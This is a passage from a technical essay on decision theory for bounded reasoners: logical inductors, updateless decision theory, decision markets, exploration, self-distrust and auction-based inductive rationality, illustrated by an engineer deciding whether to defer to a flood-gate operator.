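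The proof also relies on the number of days being fixed, because each further day adds another approximate equality. Suppose each equality is off by $1/\sqrt{n}$ on day $n$. Thirty of them are off by at most $30/\sqrt{n}$ in total, which tends to zero. But if the agent looks $\sqrt{n}$ days ahead, the errors can add up to 1 however large $n$ is. The actual error may be larger, because newly added equalities have had less time to become accurate. Appel compares the agent to someone considering a swim to an island that keeps receding. That person may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but still stay ashore because they don't quite trust themselves to keep going at every stage.

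Deferring to a successor is also unsafe if the successor has lost relevant information. The proof gives traders a complete record of the agent's past actions, but an agent might keep only a recent record and assume that it acted in character before that. Suppose the engineer considers following a timetable for a month and asks what she would think at the end. If her log covers only the last week, her later self will assume that she used her own judgement for the first three weeks. That later opinion would be about a month that did not happen, so she cannot use it to evaluate the plan.

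Finally, the value depends only on the actions, so the agent can always calculate afterward what value a different action would have produced. This helps it in some of the puzzles from the previous section, where it learns to cross the troll's bridge and to ignore the letter demanding $1,000. But it also learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because with the contents held fixed, both boxes are always worth more. A setting like this cannot represent problems in which someone predicts the agent's action, so it leaves out the cases where the engineer most needs a successor that keeps to a plan.

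### Turning a market's learning into updates

To cover those cases, the agent has to combine UDT with a logical inductor. UDT needs a list of possible observations so it can choose a response to each, but a reasoner that learns by thinking has no obvious such list. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete set of prices as its observation, so that a policy gives an action for every set of prices the agent might have.

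On any day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence that lists all of those probabilities is far longer than any of the sentences they belong to, so the inductor has not yet assigned it a probability. UDT cannot calculate the value of a policy without that probability.

*Bayesian logical induction*, which Eisenstat devised and Demski and colleagues set out in 2025, fills in the missing probabilities. It starts with a logical inductor $\mathbb{Q}$ whose prices respect "and", "or" and "not" every day. Each day, the sentences the market actually prices are called "small" and the rest are called "large". If the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, one can give large sentences any prices without making the market exploitable. Eisenstat uses this freedom to define a second market, $\mathbb{P}$, which agrees with $\mathbb{Q}$ on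 small sentences apart from rounding.

Let $q$ be a possible list of prices and $q[\phi]$ the price it gives to $\phi$. For any later day $m > n$, the new market must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi \mid \mathbb{Q}_m = q) = q[\phi].$$

On the supposition that the later prices are $q$, the agent adopts them. If it supposes two lists from different days, the later list counts. The probabilities of the lists must also average out to today's price:

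$$\mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_q \mathbb{P}_{n-1}(\mathbb{Q}_n = q)\, q[\phi].$$

The engineer could do this calculation for the rain gauge but not for the simulation. Each day's change in prices now counts as an ordinary update on one new fact, that day's list of prices, which UDT can treat as its observation.

The first of these conditions has the form of Reflection, and Eisenstat imposes it here by definition. An ordinary logical inductor trusts itself because traders would profit if it didn't, but large sentences are the ones traders don't bet on. Bayesian logical induction therefore makes the agent's trust in its later prices exact without giving any further evidence that those prices are reliable.

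The conditions also permit some poor beliefs. The agent could be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. This satisfies both conditions, but the agent then gives zero probability to every price change that actually happens. Its small beliefs will probably give less probability to prices staying the same, so the two sets of beliefs conflict. Demski and colleagues take this as a sign that large sentences need further constraints.

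They also want constraints that would stop poor early prices from doing lasting harm. Suppose Omega's coin in counterfactual mugging has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first lets you watch some practice tosses. After nine heads in nine tosses, the chance of another head is $10/11$, which is the break-even point for paying. If Omega bases its prediction on what you would do after seeing those same tosses, UDT 1.1 refuses to pay after ten heads in ten tosses. If Omega averages over everything you might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays no matter how the practice tosses landed.

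UDT thus uses the evidence when it has no reason to ignore it. To see why, let $c$ be the supposition that the agent responds to observation $o_1$ in a certain way. Its expected value splits into branches, one for each possible observation:

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid c) = \sum_o p(o \mid c)\, \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid c, o).$$

If $c$ hardly affects the probability of any branch, or the value of any branch except $o_1$, then only the $o_1$ term matters to the choice, so the agent acts as if it had updated on $o_1$. A bounded agent with this structure could start from bad prices and still act on what it later worked out, except where another agent's prediction connected the branches.

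Demski and colleagues do not know how to guarantee this structure in a logical inductor. The agent would need sensible beliefs about large sentences of the form "if my prices were $q$, I would do $a$", and they suggest two constraints that might help. The first requires the expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the expectations. The second, proposed by Soto, requires an agent that believes a general claim to believe its instances at least as strongly, including instances too long for the market to price. They conjecture, but do not prove, that some version of these constraints would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with a bounded reasoner.

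## What if the prediction changes the outcome, or deference is never tried?

An agent that underestimates its successor will overrule it, and so never learn how well the successor would have done. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 rules this out with an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. A market doesn't make the assumption unnecessary, because traders correct a low price only if their bets settle, and bets on the successor's performance don't settle if the agent never defers.

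Suppose deferring to the operator about the gates would be worth 10 to the town, and locking them is worth 5. The engineer's market prices each choice with a *conditional contract*, which pays according to how the night turns out if she makes that choice. If she doesn't, the market cancels the contract and refunds everyone. The contract on locking trades at 5 and the contract on deferring trades at 3, so she locks the gates. A trader who knows that deferring is worth 10 buys the contract on it, hoping to gain 7, but gets the 3 back on Wednesday. The same thing happens every night. Because of the refunds, nobody gains or loses on the deferring contract, and its price stays at 3.

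Proposals for real decision markets work this way. In *Futarchy Details*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests deciding whether to fire a chief executive by comparing two markets in the company's share price, one for each decision. He would cancel the trades in the market for the decision that isn't made.

Cancelling bets on the option not chosen can even make it profitable to bring about the worse decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result of this kind by Othman and Sandholm, about a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision itself. Suppose a deferring contract trades at 9 and is worth 10, while a locking contract trades at 8 and is worth 5. The trader can gain 1 on each deferring contract bought, or 3 on each locking contract sold, but gains the 3 only if the engineer locks the gates. To make that happen, the trader can sell deferring contracts until their price drops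 below that of locking contracts. Those sales cost the trader nothing, because the market cancels them when the engineer locks the gates.

### Five or ten

Scott Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that a logical inductor can have this fault. His agent must take either 5 or 10, and its score is the number it takes. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the score for each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the 5 every time.

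To build one, Garrabrant gives a single trader most of the starting wealth. That trader spends it all on conditional contracts that keep the estimate for the 5 accurate and the estimate for the 10 below it. The agent therefore takes the 5, which makes the trader's bets on the 5 correct and voids its bets on the 10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day, and no other trader has enough money to move the price.

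The inductor's theorems don't prevent this because, as with self-trust, a conditional estimate involves dividing by the probability of the condition. If the engineer defers half the time, an error of a tenth of a cent in the price of "she defers and things go well" moves the estimate by a fifth of a cent. If she defers one night in a thousand, the same error can move it by a dollar. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) makes the general point that estimates get worse as their condition becomes less likely.

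One reader asked Garrabrant whether it would help to fund traders who bet that every action has some minimum probability. It wouldn't, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. Sam Eisenstat pointed out another solution to this particular problem. The agent's score follows from its definition, so "if I take the 10, I score 10" has a short proof. An inductor that prices proven sentences at one dollar and respects logic every day will therefore value the 10 correctly. But he added that this does not solve the cases of interest, in which the agent has to learn the payoffs from experience. The engineer is in that position, because it cannot prove what the operator would achieve.

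### Two prices that both come true

Distrust can also last when every price is right and every bet settles. Suppose the operator can do well only if the repair crew turns up, and the town's results are as follows.

| | Crew comes | Crew stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer defers | 10 | 2 |
| Engineer locks the gates | 5 | 5 |

Each Monday the market posts a price for the claim "this week's plan will succeed". If the price is above 50 cents, the engineer defers, the crew comes, and the plan succeeds. Otherwise, she locks the gates, the crew stays home, and the plan fails.

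Two standard theorems about logical inductors show that no efficient trader can exploit the market in either pattern. Suppose the plan succeeds every week in some town, whatever the price. A logical inductor exists for that town, and its price for each week's claim tends to a dollar. The price is therefore at or below 50 cents in only finitely many weeks, and changing those prices to a dollar leaves the market a logical inductor. If the town that reacts to prices uses this market, the price is above 50 cents every week, so the plan succeeds every week. Traders face the same prices and outcomes as in the first town, so no efficient trader can exploit the market. If we start instead from a town where the plan always fails, the same steps give a market for the reacting town in which the price tends to zero and the plan always fails.

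One town gets 10 a week and the other gets 5, but a trader has nothing to correct in either. The engineer in the second town is even right that deferring would go badly, because if she deferred in a week when the price was low, no crew would come and the town would get 2.

*On decision-prediction fixed points* gives a more familiar example of self-fulfilling beliefs. People who believe they are competent try to improve and so become competent, while people who doubt themselves don't try and so don't improve.

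If the engineer knew how the town reacted, she could choose the higher price. But the town's reaction is hard to learn from experience in the worse town. A trader who thinks a high price would prove accurate and one who thinks it wouldn't both expect the plan to fail this week, so this week's result cannot favour either.

The operator may also influence events through his forecasts, and if he is paid for accuracy, this gives him a reason to misreport. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a *fixed point* if it still matches the expert's beliefs once he has made it. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. Suppose the chance of a flood is 30 per cent plus half of whatever chance the operator announces, because warnings draw people away from the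 sandbags. If he announces 60 per cent, the chance is 60 per cent, and his expected squared error is 0.24. If he announces 100 per cent, the chance rises to 80 per cent and his expected error falls to 0.20. He therefore does best by announcing that a flood is certain, although he doesn't believe it and the announcement makes a flood more likely. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes, but no scoring rule does this for questions with more than two possible answers.

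### Distrusting one's own later self

The engineer can get stuck in the same way with nobody else involved. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026) treats one agent at different times as a series of players in a game. The game has infinitely many identical steps, each with its own player, who sees all earlier choices and then makes one. All the players share the aim of maximising total reward, with later rewards discounted. Each has beliefs about how its successors will respond to any history of choices. The agent is *locally rational* if no player could expect a better total by changing only its own choice.

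The post describes a locally rational agent whose players are all certain and correct about their successors, yet which does badly forever. A simple example has options worth 0, 1 and 2 at each step, with each step counting for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Every player takes the 1 as long as all earlier players did. Once any player does something else, all later players take the 0. Keeping to this pattern is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, while a player who takes the 2 gets 2 and then nothing. So each player does better by taking the 1, even though taking the 2 at every step would be worth 20.

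This shows that a shared aim and accurate predictions don't guarantee trust between an agent and its later selves. But the pattern depends on a threat that the later players would have no reason to carry out. If one of them took the 2, its successors would hurt themselves by taking the 0. The post acknowledges this and suggests that the threat is credible only for an agent that sees itself as completely distrustful. The low price in the town with the repair crew is harder to escape, because the crew actually stays at home.

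The post also describes Dean, who stays up late working because he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean will work hard even after a good night's sleep. It conjectures that a shared identity, such as "I am a hard worker", can replace calculations about what later selves will do. Dean already has that identity and still stays up late, so the identity would also have to include some trust in his later selves. The post leaves a formal statement and proof of the conjecture to future work.

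### Trying the other option at random

An untested price can be tested through *epsilon exploration*, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the prices. If the engineer defers on one random night in a hundred, traders who bought the deferring contract at 3 receive 10 on those nights, and the price rises. Garrabrant confirms that an agent exploring in this way learns to take the 10 on all but at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of occasions. Once the engineer has learned to defer, she still locks the gates at random one night in a hundred, which lowers her average payoff by 0.05 a night.

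A similar rule appears in research on decision markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) gives every action a positive probability and adjusts the payouts so that forecasters expect to earn what they would in separate markets that always settle. If the engineer defers one night in a hundred, a bet on deferring has to pay a hundred times as much on that night. The principal must therefore sometimes take actions that the forecasts rate as worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids this by having experts forecast a substitute measure, so the principal can pick the action that looks best. The engineer could settle bets on both settings according to an independent panel's later conclusions. Her prices would then be estimates of those conclusions, which may be wrong about the setting nobody used.

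*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that randomising works only by cutting the link between prices and decisions. That seems too strong if the engineer follows the prices on 99 nights out of 100, though her traders would have to accept very large stakes on the remaining night.

Randomising is a much worse idea when a handover cannot be undone. Suppose that an operator who once gets control can change the locks. If the engineer defers with a 1 per cent chance each night, the probability that she still has control after 300 nights is about 5 per cent. Exploring less and less often does not save her if the trials never stop. With a chance of $1/(n+1)$ on night $n$, the probability that she has kept control through night $N$ is

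$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \dots \times \tfrac{N}{N+1} = \tfrac{1}{N+1},$$

which tends to zero. With a chance of $1/(n+1)^2$, she has an even chance of never handing over at all, but then the market may never see a single result. And since a permanent handover happens only once, its result comes too late to help her decide.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe wherever such traps exist, and that the usual models hide this because they score each round separately, so a disaster in one round does not affect later ones. The post proposes that the agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, and ask a human whenever an action might be a trap. That suits an AI system deciding whether to leave a choice to people, because deferring is then the cautious option. It is less helpful to people deciding whether to give an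 AI system permanent control, because whoever they asked for advice would already have to know how the handover would turn out.

The post also predicts that an agent would remove its own exploration step as it matured, so exploration would not tile. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the agent might see that it needs the step to reason about its alternatives.

### Announcing the trial

Random trials also give misleading results when others respond to what they expect the agent to do. In the town with the crew, if the engineer defers one night unannounced, nobody is on the riverbank and the outcome is worth 2. The market's estimate for deferring becomes 2, which is correct for unannounced deference, and the engineer becomes more confident in locking the gates. In Garrabrant's example, an agent gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the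 5. The predictor cannot foresee the random trials, so its expectation is the same whichever action a trial selects. The agent finds that taking the 10 always yields slightly more, settles on it, and misses the larger reward.

In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski proposes exploring in a way that others can foresee. If the engineer published her trial nights in advance, the crew would come and the 10 would appear in the market's data. But Demski points out that an inductor that can predict its own trials can also predict which nights won't have one, so its estimates for the action not taken on those nights are again unreliable. Demski also notes that a player who predictably cooperates lets others take advantage.

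Demski suggests addressing the second difficulty by trying out policies instead of single actions. One candidate, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating, so the other player gains by cooperating more. He concedes that a shrewd opponent might refuse to cooperate with NicerBot and hold out for a more generous policy. He addresses the first difficulty by having an early stage of the market schedule the trials, which it can't foresee but other agents with more computing time can. This became the policy selection method described earlier.

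Announcing the trials also tells an operator with aims of his own on which nights to behave well.

### Bidding for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces bets about actions with bids to choose them. In each round $t$, the agent chooses an option and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory does not involve the rewards that the other options would have given.

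A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent also announces an estimate $e_t$ of its own reward, and it *rejects* a hypothesis on any round when $h_t > e_t$. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have good grounds, in the form of a set $M$ of rounds on which it followed the recommendation and the hypothesis fell short. The record

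$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must tend to minus infinity over the rounds $T$ on which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The paper suggests $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ on round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so it can always eventually afford another trial, but the total allowance per round tends to zero.

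Suppose the engineer decides by an auction between three hypotheses, with the earlier values divided by ten.

| Hypothesis | Recommendation | Promise | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock the gates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Open them fully at dusk | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Leave them to the operator | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Hypothesis 1 can afford its bid of 0.5 after one night and wins most of the early auctions. Hypothesis 3 needs 51 nights of allowances before it can outbid 0.5. It then wins, collects 1.0, and can afford its full bid of 0.9 from then on. Hypothesis 2 occasionally saves enough to win a night but loses most of its money each time. Once it has to outbid 0.9, each of its trials comes about sixteen times later than the last.

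A hypothesis can't block deference here by predicting that it will go badly, because a low bid loses the auction. In Garrabrant's example, by contrast, the rich trader held down the price of the 10 at no cost. To prevent deference to the operator in this auction, a rich hypothesis would have to bid more than 0.9 for locking the gates and lose over 0.4 every night until its money ran out.

The main guarantee concerns an option that the agent can efficiently recognise and that pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, where an efficient program can compute $L_t$. In the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of the $L_t$:

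$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - L_t) \ge 0.$$

The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$. The option's reward is always at least $L_t$, so the hypothesis's record never becomes negative, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least $L_t$. These estimates don't exceed the agent's rewards on average, so its rewards must also be at least $L_t on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for an option whose payoffs look random to the agent: the agent's average reward is at least the mean of those payoffs.

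So if deferring reliably yields 10, the engineer will come to defer, or do at least as well some other way. The guarantee doesn't require her to understand the operator, predict his settings or agree with his forecasts, because "leave it to him" is a very short program.

The result still holds only in the limit. If "leave it to him" were tenth on the list instead of third, it would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ nights of allowances before it could outbid 0.5. The agent also needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses have. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, promise a reward of 1 for a different option, and so never be tested. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, which is as dangerous as random exploration if one of the tests is irreversible.

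The paper doesn't require the agent to minimise *regret*, the gap between what it got and what another option would have paid. Suppose an agent chooses option A with probability $p$ and option B otherwise. A pays $0.25 + 0.5p$, and B pays $0.25p$ more than A. An agent certain to choose A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent certain to choose B gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because A would have paid the same.

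### When both sides learn this way

The guarantee applies to the engineer's problem with the crew only if deferring yields 10 whenever she does it. If the crew can work out the result of each auction beforehand, they come on trial nights and she learns to defer. These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. If the crew instead goes by her habits from last month, nobody comes on trial nights.

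Suppose the crew is also an agent of this kind, with the same payoffs as the town except that it gets 2 for a wasted trip and 5 for staying at home. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each player eventually averages at least what it could secure alone, here 5, and that two such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any joint pattern that gives each more than that. For example, they could cooperate every week and get 10 each, or cooperate one week in a hundred, otherwise stay apart, and average 5.05. In the paper's proof, a poor pattern can last because each player tests its more ambitious hypotheses in rounds when the other happens to respond badly.

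This is encouraging for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and several standard learning methods always end in mutual defection. But the theorem doesn't determine which pattern will emerge, so learning by auction leaves the town with the same two possibilities it had with prices.

### Plans that take more than one step

The theory covers only agents that maximise the reward of the present round, but keeping a promise to leave the gates shut until noon takes several decisions. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which reports joint work with Eisenstat, explains why auctions for whole plans are difficult. If each step goes to the highest bidder, a hypothesis that has paid for the first half of a plan can lose the second half. At ten o'clock, a rival that bids slightly more for opening the gates outbids the hypothesis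 that was keeping them shut, and the promise to the crew is broken as before.

The auction could instead sell a whole sequence of actions for a single payment. It would then need a rule for better offers that arrive partway through. If the owner can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy long sequences of future actions cheaply and use the steady income to keep other hypotheses out.

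Forcing the owner to sell can also lead the agent to choose a worse plan. Suppose a plan starts on day 1, a fair coin lands on day 2, and on day 3 the plan pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails. It pays 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should bid up to 10. But a later bidder, or "hyena", can wait for the coin to land and buy the plan for 11 only if it lands heads. The first bidder then gets 11 or 5, an average of 8, and will bid no more than 8. If another plan is guaranteed to pay 9, the agent chooses that one and gets 1 less on average than the first plan would have paid.

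The first bidder could protect itself by making its bids depend on the coin, but in a realistic plan it would have to track every event that might attract a hyena. A separate prediction market could supply that information. According to the post, the problem of untaken actions may return if such a market is tied too closely to the auction. Oesterheld and colleagues remark in a footnote that auctions for combinations of decisions could optimise those decisions jointly, but they do not develop the idea.

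*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a method that uses no auction. An agent looks one step ahead and values the position it reaches by predicting how it will behave from there. As it learns that its later self also looks one step ahead, its choices in effect account for two steps, then three, and so on. Under further assumptions, this approaches the best long-term plan. But each longer plan depends on the agent's prediction of its own later behavior, so an engineer who starts out expecting Tuesday's decision-maker to break the promise would plan around that expectation.
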